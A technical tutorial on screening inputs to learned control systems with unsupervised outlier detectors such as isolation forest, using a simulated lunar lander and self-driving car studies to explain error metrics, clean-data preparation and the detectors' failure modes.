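# Unsupervised outlier detection for screening inputs to learned control systems

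## What an input screen does and how its errors are counted

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, trained to map each observation to an action. Such controllers steer vehicles, move robots and run industrial processes. Training covers only some of the conditions in which a controller will operate. Inputs from other conditions are called out-of-distribution, and there is no guarantee that the controller will respond to them sensibly.

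An input screen is a separate program that checks each input before the controller acts on it. Engineers fit it to recordings of normal operation. It gives each new input an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual inputs, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers also call it a runtime monitor. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the term "safety wrapper" for a closely related tool that compares a system's observed behaviour with its learned behaviour.

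### One pass of the control loop

A controller that picks an action 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each pass of its loop. In each pass, the sensors deliver an observation, and the screen scores it and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the controller receives the observation and picks an action, the machine moves, and the loop repeats. If the score is above the threshold, the screen raises an alarm and a fallback takes over, which may be a safe action, a simpler controller or a human. The engineer fits the detector beforehand on one part of the clean data and sets the threshold on a separate part, called the calibration set.

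The screen has to finish within one pass of the control loop. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) timed two screens for a simulated car that took a camera frame every 50 milliseconds. One screen took about 2 milliseconds. The other, which generated ten reconstructions of each frame, took 37 milliseconds, which fits within that interval but would be too slow for a 20-millisecond loop.

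A controller with an ordinary policy cannot flag unfamiliar inputs itself, because no part of the policy measures how familiar an input is. A network with one output per action picks the action with the highest output, whatever the input. Cai and Koutsoukos write that typical deep networks cannot estimate whether an input is out-of-distribution, and Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, add that such networks are often overconfident when they are wrong.

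In Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated car, one network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a learned controller set the brakes from that distance and the car's own speed. They trained the distance network with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20, and its average error in testing was about half a metre. In one run they raised the rain setting above 20. The rain was only a visual effect and did not affect the brakes. The distances sent to the controller looked ordinary throughout, but the error grew to almost 11 metres and the car hit the one ahead.

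*Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) uses the randomness of the policy's own choice of action as the anomaly score, on the idea that training makes this choice less random in familiar states. According to the paper, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar states are likely to overlap, so the method would probably not separate them perfectly.

A controller's mistakes also affect its later inputs. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) stress in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that each action shapes the next state, and so every later observation and action. One bad action can move the machine further from the states seen in training, and the next action is then likely to be worse.

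### The lunar lander

*Lunar Lander*, a simulated spacecraft task from the Gymnasium library of control tasks, is a convenient test case. The craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push. The controller receives an observation of eight numbers and has four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine.

| Number | Meaning | Declared range |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | horizontal position and height, with the landing pad at (0, 0) | −2.5 to 2.5 |
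| vx, vy | horizontal and vertical speed | −10 to 10 |
| θ | tilt, in radians | −2π to 2π |
| ω | rate of turning | −10 to 10 |
| c1, c2 | whether each leg touches the ground | 0 or 1 |

A flight ends when the craft's body hits the ground, or when the craft drifts off the side of the screen or comes to rest. The simulator (*lunar_lander.py*) advances the physics by a fiftieth of a second per action, which gives the 50 decisions a second assumed here.

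A check against the declared ranges would pass almost any fault. A flight ends once x passes 1 in either direction, so x never gets near its declared limit of 2.5. According to a comment in the source file, the useful range of all these numbers is about −1 to 1, with occasional spikes. The screen therefore has to learn the much smaller region that normal flights occupy.

### Learning from normal data only

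"Unsupervised" here means that the engineer fits the detector only to recordings assumed to be normal, without any labelled faults. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses the word in this sense. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a guide for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, instead uses "unsupervised" only for fitting on data that contains outliers, and calls fitting on clean data "semi-supervised".

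Outlier detection looks for odd points in a dataset that already contains some, while novelty detection starts from clean data and tests whether each new point belongs with it. Screening a controller's inputs is novelty detection, but most of the usual methods come from outlier detection. One of these is local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the area around a point is with the areas around its neighbours. Users of scikit-learn must switch on a special mode before it will score new points properly.

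What an alarm means depends on whether the task is outlier detection or novelty detection. MathWorks' *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, a guide for users of the MATLAB software, applies the same methods to both tasks, using 24,075 records of human movement. For outlier detection, the user assumes that 5 per cent of the records are outliers. Isolation forest, a method based on random splits of the data, then flags 4.96 per cent, a figure that follows from that assumption. For novelty detection, the user fits the forest on half the records, sets the threshold at the highest score among them, and tests the other half. The forest flags one of those 12,037 records.

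Repeated faults are another reason to treat the tasks separately. A jammed sensor that reports the same value for hundreds of steps produces a tight cluster of points. A method designed to find outliers in sparse regions of a mixed recording may classify this cluster as normal. A detector fitted to clean data can still flag the cluster if clean points are rare there. If the supposedly clean recordings already included the jammed sensor, the detector will treat its readings as normal.

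### Kinds of anomaly and kinds of fault

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compares 30 detection algorithms on 57 datasets. It includes several kinds of artificial anomalies, and the procedures used to generate them define each kind fairly exactly.

A global anomaly lies far from the normal data as a whole. Han and colleagues generated such anomalies by drawing each feature uniformly from a range slightly wider than the one in the data. For the lander, a tilt of 3 radians would be a global anomaly, because the craft is almost upside down and no good flight tilts nearly that far.

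A local anomaly is unusual only in comparison with its neighbours. Here, local anomalies were generated by modelling the normal data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and then drawing points from the same clusters with five times the variance. For example, suppose that clean flights tilt by up to 0.3 radians high above the ground but by no more than 0.03 just over the pad. A tilt of 0.15 just over the pad would be a local anomaly, because it is normal for the flight as a whole but too large for that position.

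In a dependency anomaly, each feature has an ordinary value, but the values lack their usual relation to one another. Han and colleagues made these anomalies by drawing each feature independently. For example, a lander might report both legs on the ground at a height of 1.2. Leg contact occurs at the end of every good landing and a height of 1.2 occurs near the start of every flight, but the two never occur together. A screen that checked each of the eight features separately would catch the upside-down craft but miss the other two examples.

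Faults also differ in where they enter the loop. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) defines a sensory anomaly as one that changes the observation but not how the environment works. A noisy height reading on the lander is a sensory fault. The paper's "semantic" anomaly, more plainly a dynamics fault, changes which state follows from a given state and action. Stronger gravity, wind and an engine that doesn't respond to commands are all dynamics faults.

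A dynamics fault can be very hard to see in a single observation, because the evidence lies in how each observation follows from the previous one. If the lander's gravity strengthens from its default of −10 to −11.5, for example, the first observation after the change is practically identical to a clean one. By the scaling in the source file, gravity normally changes the vertical-speed number by about −0.027 per step, and the stronger gravity adds only −0.004. After a full second without correction the gap would reach 0.2, but a competent controller fires its engine and hides part of it.

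Sensory faults can go undetected in the same way. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a set of fault tests run on this lander, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every delayed observation is a real state from a good flight. The best of their eight detectors scored a delayed observation above a clean one only about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

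### Counting the errors

A screen can fail to raise an alarm during a fault, or raise one when there is no fault. Suppose an engineer runs a screen over 20 clean lander flights of 500 steps each, and over another 1,000 steps recorded during faults.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean steps | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |
| Abnormal steps | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of abnormal steps that raise an alarm, here 820 out of 1,000, or 82 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean steps that raise one, here 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5 per cent.

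A false-alarm rate of half a per cent over 10,000 steps gives 50 false alarms in 200 seconds of flight, or one every four seconds on average. How much this matters depends on how the alarms are distributed across episodes. If all 50 occur in two flights, 10 per cent of clean episodes contain a false alarm; if they are spread evenly, every episode does. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts steps or episodes.

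The two rates also do not give the chance that a particular alarm is genuine. In the table, 50 of the 870 alarms, or about 6 per cent, are false. If the same screen were used where only one step in a thousand was abnormal, about 86 per cent of its alarms would be false.

Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers comparing detectors often prefer a measure that doesn't require one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The 70 per cent for delayed observations is an AUROC of 0.70. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that AUROC gives no rule for when to raise the alarm, so a deployed detector still needs a threshold.

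The false-alarm rate at 95% detection reflects practical use more closely than AUROC does. It is the share of clean inputs flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of abnormal ones, and a detector with no information scores about 95%. Detectors with similar AUROCs can have very different false-alarm rates. In the lander tests of Mittag and colleagues, the best detector for a sticking engine had an AUROC of 0.919 and a false-alarm rate of 51%, while the best for exaggerated motion had an AUROC of 0.927 and a false-alarm rate of 17%. Both rates would be too high for flight. Finding this threshold also requires examples of the fault, so an engineer with only clean data cannot set a screen this way.

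Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of a fault to the first alarm. On the lander, the detector with the highest average AUROC (0.874) was a dynamics-model detector, which predicts the next state from the current state and action and scores the error. It was also the slowest of the eight, with an average delay of 272 steps, or over five seconds. A detector that used summary statistics of recent observations had a slightly lower AUROC (0.839) and an average delay of 49 steps. Much of the gap came from the threshold, which for the dynamics-model detector was the highest score seen on held-out clean data. The averages also include flights with no alarm, which Mittag and colleagues counted as a delay of 334 steps, all the time left in the flight.

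Whether a delay is acceptable depends on the machine. At one setting, the slower of the two car screens had no false alarms in 108 clean runs, no misses in 92 rainy ones, and an average delay of just under 19 frames. That is a little under a second, in which the car would travel about 25 metres at the runs' starting speeds. Cai and Koutsoukos chose their settings by searching for a short average delay. That search requires faulty runs, so a screen tuned only on clean data might not do as well.

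A screen's detection coverage combines these measures. It is the list of fault types and severities, from a stated set, that the screen catches in time at the threshold it will use. Coverage should be reported as a list because an average over faults can hide a type that the screen never catches. The list should include severity because detection can depend on it. For exaggerated motion of the lander, the dynamics-model detector's AUROC fell from 0.93 at the strongest setting tested to 0.61 at the weakest. Measuring coverage requires injecting faults on purpose.

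### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

All of these measures assume it is already settled which inputs are abnormal, and a screen detects unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for what engineers want to know, which is whether the network is about to make a mistake. When they brightened test images by a factor of two, a classifier's accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points, but it still got more than 80 per cent right. A screen that rejected all those images would mostly discard correct answers. The same classifier also made mistakes on images much like its training data, and a screen for unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to reject those.

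Control systems have the same problem. Cai and Koutsoukos also ran 105 episodes in which lines painted on the road were meant to mislead a self-driving car. Their screens flagged all 105, but the car crashed in only 69. The other 36 alarms count as false if the screen is meant to prevent crashes, but not if it is meant to detect unusual roads. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tries to make alarms match failures more closely by looking for several unusual observations in a row together with uncertainty in the robot's choice of action, rather than for a single unusual input.

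An input screen misses mistakes that a control system makes on familiar inputs. For example, a lander that learned the wrong action for some common height and speed will repeat that mistake in states that look normal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a version of this for aircraft, in which the image looks valid and the output is confident, but the internal features that the output normally relies on are missing. Dario and colleagues therefore separate three kinds of monitor, which check whether the system is inside its intended operating conditions, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the network itself is behaving abnormally. An input screen is the second kind.

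## Choosing the signals to screen and preparing clean data

A detector can read the raw observation, the observation together with the action, the activations in the controller's hidden layers, or the scores at its output. If the controller has no memory or randomness, the observation determines the other signals, so they contain no additional information. The choice still matters because it changes which inputs are close together.

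### Observations and actions

The raw observation takes the least work to screen. On the lander it is eight numbers per step, the detector can score them before the controller starts work, and the engineer needs no access to the controller's network. Sensor faults that produce odd values or combinations, such as leg contact high above the ground, show up directly. The detector mostly misses delayed readings and stronger gravity because each observation still looks ordinary on its own. It also gives no extra weight to the numbers that matter most to the controller, so harmless oddities can raise alarms as easily as dangerous ones.

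Adding the current action to the detector's input usually helps little. A controller that always picks its highest-scoring action will pick the same one whenever it receives the same observation, so the action adds no new information. It helps when something other than the controller can affect the action, for example when the engineer logs the command that reached the engine and a software fault has altered it. Including the action also delays the alarm, because the screen has to wait for the controller to choose.

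An action is more useful when screened together with the observations before and after it. If the controller fires an upright lander's main engine and the vertical-speed value still drops by 0.027 in one step, as it does under gravity alone, the engine has failed. Both observations look normal on their own. Screens that score windows of consecutive steps use this kind of evidence.

### Camera images

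The distance between two raw images is a poor measure of how much their contents differ. A 100-by-100-pixel image of a road might be black (0) except for a lane marking, a vertical white (1) line two pixels wide. The usual distance between two images is the square root of the summed squared differences between matching pixels.

| Change to the image | Distance from the original |
|---|---|
| The line moves two pixels sideways | 20.0 |
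| The line disappears | 14.1 |
| The black background brightens by 0.1 | 9.9 |
| A white obstacle of 5 by 5 pixels appears on the road | 5.0 |

A slight sway of the car produces the largest distance, and the obstacle produces the smallest. Isolation forest does no better on raw pixels because each split uses a single pixel, which reveals very little about a scene.

The common remedy is to compress each image first. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Engineers train it on clean images, then either pass the code to an outlier detector or use the error in the rebuilt image as the anomaly score. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) tested monitors of this kind on simulated self-driving cars in abnormal conditions. The monitors predicted 77 per cent of the cars' misbehaviours,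 up to six seconds ahead.

Compression can also remove the fault. The obstacle in the table covers 25 of 10,000 pixels, so an autoencoder could omit it from the compressed code and rebuild 99.75 per cent of the image correctly. *ActProbe* (2026), a study of failure detection for robots, notes that visual features tended to contribute less than low-dimensional signals in earlier work. If a machine has both a camera and ordinary sensors, it makes sense to score their data separately so that hundreds of image features do not outweigh a few positions and speeds.

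### Output scores

Another way to compress an image is to use the network's own output. An image classifier usually ends in a softmax, which turns its raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2021) ran a trained classifier on a validation set, fitted an isolation forest to the resulting probabilities, and used the forest to score the probabilities of each new image. This method requires no changes to the classifier.

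The researchers trained classifiers on five image sets and tested each against six sets of unfamiliar images. They used scikit-learn's default settings for the forest. The simplest rival method used only the highest probability and treated a low value as a sign that the image was unfamiliar.

| Training images | Classifier error | AUROC, forest | AUROC, highest probability | Detection rate at 5% false alarms, forest | Detection rate at 5% false alarms, highest probability |
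|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 1% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 97% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 3% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 70% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 15% | 0.71 | 0.86 | 6% | 50% |
| Cassava leaves | 14% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 23% | 31% |
| Car models | 34% | 0.78 | 0.66 | 25% | 4% |

Both methods had an average AUROC of 0.85 over the five sets. On that measure, Diers and Pigorsch fairly describe the forest's results as comparable to those of specialised methods. But at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the forest caught an average of 44 per cent of unfamiliar images, the lowest of the five methods they tried. On CIFAR-100 it did barely better than chance. A supervised detector did much better, with an average AUROC of 0.92, but they had to train it on food photographs that stood in for unfamiliar inputs.

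All of these tests used still images, and a control policy's outputs provide less information. The lander's four action probabilities add up to one, so only three of them can vary freely, while the state has eight numbers. A controller might put nearly all its probability on one side engine at an ordinary tilt of 0.3 radians and do the same at an extreme tilt of 3. A brake controller may output only a single number. Output scores can reveal when a controller is unusually uncertain, as the work on policy entropy assumed, and they take very little extra computation because the controller has already produced the outputs. But they miss confident mistakes, such as the ordinary-looking distances that the simulated car's network produced in heavy rain.

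### Hidden layers

The activations of a hidden layer lie between these extremes. A lander controller might have 64 units in its last hidden layer, which gives the detector 64 numbers per step. Training tends to shrink differences that don't affect the action and enlarge those that do, so a detector that uses activations may raise fewer alarms over unfamiliar but harmless inputs. For the same reason, it can miss a fault in a signal the controller barely uses, such as a leg-contact sensor. Delayed observations remain hard to detect because they produce the same activations as a good flight.

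An early version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest* (2020), fitted an isolation forest to the last convolutional layer of a medical image classifier. Luan, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, then fitted either isolation forest or local outlier factor to one or more hidden layers and used the fitted detector as a runtime monitor. They judged the detectors on accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are genuine), recall (the detection rate) and F1, which combines precision and recall. Local outlier factor looked promising on all four measures and on the amount of computation needed during testing.

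The finding on running time may not hold in other set-ups. *LUNAR* (2021) reports timings for isolation forest and local outlier factor on eight tables of ordinary data, with local outlier factor set to use 100 neighbours. Isolation forest was faster on every table. At the narrowest gap it took 0.33 seconds to local outlier factor's 0.42, and at the widest it took 1.37 seconds to 18.53. The running time of a hidden-layer screen depends on how many layers it reads, how many clean examples it stores and how large the forest is, so engineers need to time it on their own hardware.

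Luan and colleagues cited unsafe control commands as one reason for their work. Luan's thesis, *Towards safe and efficient application of deep neural networks* (2023), applied anomaly detectors to the hidden layers of networks that drive a car end to end. The aim was to predict how well the network would perform as conditions drifted from those in training, which is a different task from flagging a single input.

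An engineer also has to decide which layer to read. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to whole concepts. No single layer is best for every kind of unfamiliar input, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a separate detector at each of several layers, along with a rule that picks the best layer for each input.

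Recent work applies these ideas to vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *SAFE* (2025) uses their internal features but trains its detector on runs labelled as successes or failures, so it is not unsupervised. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, need no failure data. They compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the last hidden layer's features f over the policy's training data, and score new features by the squared Mahalanobis distance:

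d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

With a single feature, this distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With many features, it also accounts for how the features normally vary together. The policy plans several movements at once and has a separate set of features for each, so the anomaly score is the largest distance among them. These policies generate each movement from random noise, which changes the features even when the image stays the same. Seligmann and colleagues therefore compute the features from one fixed noise sample.

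Seligmann and colleagues tested the feature distance on real robots, with about 80 runs per policy, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The feature distance scored 0.90 on a drawer task with a policy called X-VLA. On a task with cups it scored 0.78, while a detector that compared successive movement plans scored 0.97. They point out that a robot can fail because its plans keep changing, even when nothing in the scene looks unusual. Raising an alarm when either detector fired gave 0.91 on the drawer task and 0.93 on the cup task.

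Hidden layers have practical drawbacks too. According to *ActProbe*, internal features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, which limits how well a detector transfers between tasks. Reading these features also requires access to the network, which the makers of closed models don't provide. Retraining changes what each unit responds to, so the engineer has to refit the screen after every update.

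For a machine like the lander, it makes sense to screen the raw observation first. Hidden-layer activations are a more attractive signal when the input is an image and the engineer controls the network.

### Recording clean data

Clean data should come from the finished controller operating the machine. The engineer freezes the network's weights, switches off any random exploration left over from training, and records each observation exactly as the controller receives it. Recordings from training are a poor substitute because they include early flights in which the lander tumbled and crashed, and a screen fitted to them will give tumbling states low outlier scores. A screen fitted to flights by a human pilot or an older controller will give the new controller's normal flights high scores from the first day, because the new controller flies a little differently.

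Even a finished controller sometimes crashes the lander. Guérin and colleagues had a similar problem with an image classifier that misclassified some of its own training images. When they removed those images before fitting a monitor, it caught more of the classifier's errors and lost little precision. For the lander, this suggests removing flights that crashed. Flights that were unusual but landed well should stay, because without them rare but normal states will get high outlier scores.

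The recordings also have to cover every regime in which the machine will operate, including those that rarely occur in ordinary operation. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes real driving datasets as almost entirely uneventful, with even turns and merges scarce. For the lander, the engineer needs recordings of descents that start with a push in each direction, long and short descents, touchdowns on one leg and on both, and wind if the craft will encounter it.

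If a flight regime is missing from the training data, the detector gives a burst of high scores at the same point in every flight. Averaging over all steps can hide this burst. If touchdown takes 10 steps of a 500-step flight and each one raises an alarm, false alarms affect only 2 per cent of steps but every flight. Plotting the scores of clean flights against height would make the burst easy to see.

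Gaps in the range of recorded speeds are less obvious. In *Driving Speed as a Hidden Factor Behind Distribution Shift*, Roosild (2022) found that a toy self-driving car behaved worse at a speed absent from its training data. Testers can introduce such a speed by slowing a car down for safety. A screen that takes speed as an input and has only received full-speed recordings would probably raise alarms throughout the test.

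### Splitting by episode

The engineer needs clean data for a final check of the false-alarm rate, separate from the fitting data and the calibration set. Dividing the recordings by shuffling individual steps puts near-copies of held-out steps in the fitting data, because neighbouring steps are almost identical at 50 steps a second. If 80 per cent of the steps go to fitting, only 4 per cent of held-out steps (0.2 × 0.2) have neither immediate neighbour in the fitting data, so the other 96 per cent have a near-copy there.

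This leak makes held-out scores look too good. Suppose a detector scores each step by its distance to the nearest step in the fitting data. Neighbouring steps of one flight lie about 0.03 apart, and the closest step from any other flight is about 0.15 away. After a random split, most held-out steps score around 0.03, so a threshold of 0.05 looks generous. On the next flight, no step has a near-copy in the fitting data, so scores rise to about 0.15 and the screen raises an alarm at almost every step.

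The remedy is to put all of a flight's time steps in the same set. With 200 clean flights, an engineer might use 120 for fitting, 40 for calibration and 40 for a final check. Flights that share a random seed should also stay in the same set, and so may flights recorded on the same day or with the same hardware. Even if the 40 calibration flights contain 20,000 time steps, they provide only 40 independent examples of a flight.

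### Scaling and awkward channels

Detectors that use distances add up differences across channels, so a channel with large numbers can dominate the score. Scaling puts the channels on a common footing. A robust method subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the data:

scaled value = (value − median) / (upper quartile − lower quartile)

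The more familiar method uses the mean and standard deviation, which are sensitive to spikes. Suppose the lander's rate of turning normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.15, but one reading in a hundred jumps to 5 at touchdown. Those readings raise the standard deviation to about 0.52. A faulty reading of 0.6, which would otherwise be four standard deviations from the mean, is then only about one away and looks ordinary. The interquartile range stays close to 0.2, so the same reading is still about three interquartile ranges from the median.

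Local outlier factor needs its channels rescaled first because it doesn't correct for differences in scale. Mahalanobis distance corrects for them through its covariance matrix. Isolation forest doesn't need rescaling either, because it splits each channel at a random point between the lowest and highest values, and rescaling the channel moves the split along with the data.

The engineer should calculate the medians and ranges once, from the fitting flights, and then keep them fixed, because rescaling each flight by its own median can erase a fault. If a height sensor reads 0.2 too high for a whole flight, the flight's median is also 0.2 too high, and subtracting it removes the error.

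The formula fails for leg contact. If a leg touches the ground in 2 per cent of steps, both quartiles are 0 and so is the interquartile range. Some programmers avoid dividing by zero by adding a tiny number such as 0.000001 to the range, but this turns a contact reading of 1 into a million. Any score based on distance from the centre of the data then becomes huge whenever the leg touches the ground. It is safer to leave such channels as 0 and 1, or to fit one detector for flight and another for ground contact.

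A channel that stays constant in the clean data causes opposite errors in different detectors. Isolation forest cannot split on it, so the channel can later take any value without changing the score. Mahalanobis distance can exaggerate small changes in it. Seligmann and colleagues add a small number to the variance of every feature to keep the calculation stable. If that number were 0.000001, a shift of 0.01 in a feature that never moved during fitting would add 100 to the squared distance. Hidden units that stayed at zero in every clean flight could cause this. A simple solution is to remove constant channels from the detector and check them with a rule that raises an alarm if the value moves by more than the sensor's normal noise.

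Duplicates arise when a lander sits still on the pad, when a logger writes the same reading twice, or when someone runs the simulator twice with the same seed. Local outlier factor assigns identical points an almost infinite density, so normal points near them can get enormous scores. In isolation forest, duplicates make their own location look extremely normal and can make rarer normal states look more anomalous than they are. Engineers should therefore remove repeated readings from the fitting data but keep genuine repeats in the calibration and test flights, because a false-alarm rate has to reflect how often each reading occurs in operation.

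## Isolation forest: how it scores an input and where it fails

After recording clean flights and dividing them by episode, the engineer can fit a detector. Isolation forest makes random cuts through the clean data and counts how many it takes to isolate an observation. A point far from the others usually takes fewer cuts than one with many close neighbors.

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) introduced the method and compared it with local outlier factor, random forests and the distance-based method ORCA. Isolation forest did well on both AUROC and processing time, especially on large datasets. It also worked when the fitting data contained no anomalies, as is usual for an input screen.

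### Building the trees and computing the score

The program builds each tree as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample of the clean data, usually 256 observations.
2. Pick one feature at random, then pick a cut at random between that feature's lowest and highest values in the subsample.
3. Send observations at or below the cut to the left branch and the rest to the right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each branch, using only the observations there, until every observation is alone or the tree reaches its depth limit.

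The algorithm then draws a new subsample and builds another tree, usually until there are 100. The depth limit is the base-2 logarithm of the subsample size, rounded up, which is 8 for 256 observations.

To score a new observation, the program follows the cuts down each tree and counts them. If the tree stopped early and the final branch still holds m observations, the program adds c(m), an estimate of the further cuts needed to separate them. The total is the path length h. Its average over all the trees, E(h), gives the anomaly score:

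s = 2^(−E(h)/c(n))

c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n

Here n is the subsample size and H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, which is roughly ln(i) + 0.5772. The normaliser c(n) is the average length of an unsuccessful search in a random binary tree of n points, so it serves as a typical path length. For n = 256, it is about 10.24.

| Mean path length | Score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10.24 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.44 |

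For example, suppose the clean data have one feature, with the four values 1, 2, 3 and 10. The first cut falls uniformly at random between 1 and 10, a range of 9. It isolates the 10 if it falls between 3 and 10, a range of 7, so the probability is 7/9, or about 78 per cent.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact mean path length for data with one feature. Each gap between neighbouring values adds a fraction of a cut: the width of the gap divided by the distance from the point to the gap's far end. For the 10, this gives 1/9 + 1/8 + 7/7, or 1.24. With c(4) at about 2.17, the four scores are:

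| Value | Mean path length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.28 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 0.67 |

### Inputs outside the training range

Suppose the screen receives an input of 100. Every cut in every tree lies between 1 and 10, so 100 goes to the right each time, as 10 does, and ends in the same leaf with the same score, 0.67. An input of a million would too. Zheng and colleagues prove that, for any data with one feature, an input beyond the training range scores the same as the nearest extreme value. *Isolation Forest in Novelty Detection Scenario* (2025) also attributes the problem to the program choosing its cuts without the new point.

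In this example 100 still gets a high score, because 10 was already an outlier. Clean data seldom include such a value. If the clean values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, then 4 and 100 both score 0.56, so any threshold that lets 4 pass will also let 100 pass.

The problem extends to values inside the range. Zheng and colleagues show that the mean path length of an input between two training values interpolates linearly between theirs. So with one feature and enough trees, no new input can score higher than the most unusual training value. If the engineer sets the threshold at that value's score, the screen will never raise an alarm.

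A forest with several features can give a new combination of values a higher score than it gives any clean observation. But the score still doesn't depend on how far a feature lies outside its range in the clean data. If the largest tilt in the lander's clean data is 0.3 radians, an observation with a tilt of 3 radians gets exactly the score it would get with a tilt of 0.3, so the forest may fail to flag an upside-down lander.

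A range check fixes this. The engineer records the lowest and highest value of each feature in the fitting flights, adds a small margin, and raises an alarm whenever a value falls outside that range. This takes almost no computation, only 16 comparisons per step for the lander. These alarms count towards the screen's false-alarm rate, so the engineer should choose the margin using the calibration flights.

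An isolation forest can also include a range penalty. Cortes (2021), in *Isolation forests*, tested a rule from an earlier variant. Under this rule, a cut doesn't count towards the path length if the input lies outside the branch's range by more than the width of that range. In the set 1, 2, 3, 10, the limits at the first cut are −8 and 19. An input of 100 is beyond the limits at every cut, so its path length is 0 and its score is 1. An input of 15 is within the limits and still scores the same as 10, so a tighter range check is still useful. Over 17 datasets, the average AUROC was 0.79 with and without the penalty. Cortes fitted and scored each forest on the same data, outliers included, so this result is weak evidence about inputs outside a clean training range.

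Neither repair helps when the unusual input lies in a gap between normal regions. *Robust Random Cut Forest Based Anomaly Detection On Streams* (Guha, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes 100 samples in two clusters, one around −5 and the other around 5, and a new point at 0. Once a cut has separated the clusters, the new point is grouped with one of them and looks like a member.

### Subsample size, number of trees and contamination

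More trees make the scores less dependent on chance. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, found that scores settled quickly as they added trees, so the usual 100 is a reasonable starting point. Two forests fitted to the same data with different random seeds will still give slightly different scores, so the engineer should set the threshold again after every refit.

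The subsample size affects how much of normal operation each tree contains. If one lander regime takes up 0.2 per cent of clean steps, or one step in a typical flight, about 60 per cent of 256-step subsamples will contain no example of it. With 1,024 steps per tree, that share falls to 13 per cent. Guha and colleagues found that the same increase raised isolation forest's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.87 on seven months of New York taxi ridership data. Larger subsamples take more memory, and they can make some anomalies harder to isolate.

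The "contamination" setting changes only the threshold, not the trees or the scores. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.IsolationForest*, a value of 0.01 places the threshold so that 1 per cent of the fitting data count as outliers. The default, "auto", puts the threshold at a score of 0.5, which has no fixed relation to the false-alarm rate. For example, in the evenly spaced set 1, 2, 3, 4, both end values score above 0.5 although nothing is wrong with them. An engineer with clean data can ignore the setting and choose a threshold from the calibration flights. The library reverses the sign of the score, so lower values mean more unusual inputs.

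*Isolation Forest outlier detection on KDD Cup '99 dataset*, a worked example from the software company Seldon, shows how much depends on the threshold. It trains the forest on 400,000 normal network connections and sets the threshold using another 1,000 connections, about 5 per cent of them attacks. At that threshold, the forest does badly on one type of attack. A slightly lower threshold would catch far more, but according to the guide, it is hard to find without knowing about the attacks beforehand.

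### Masking and swamping

Masking occurs when several anomalies lie close together and make one another harder to detect. Adding a second outlier, 10.5, to the set 1, 2, 3, 10 causes masking. The first cut still tends to separate the high values from the low ones, but the tree now needs another cut to separate 10 from 10.5. The mean path length of 10 rises from 1.24 to 2.24, and its score drops from 0.67 to 0.55. Zheng and colleagues show that, for data with one feature, the gap needed to detect a whole cluster of anomalies grows with the square of the number of anomalies in it.

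Swamping occurs when normal points lie so close to anomalies that the forest needs about the same number of cuts to isolate either kind. A threshold low enough to catch the anomalies then also flags normal points.

Small subsamples reduce both problems because they thin out the data. Suppose 120 supposedly clean flights contain 60,000 steps, and a height sensor was jammed for 600 of those steps. A tree built on all the steps would contain a dense cluster of 600 jammed readings. A subsample of 256 steps would contain two or three on average, which are much easier to isolate.

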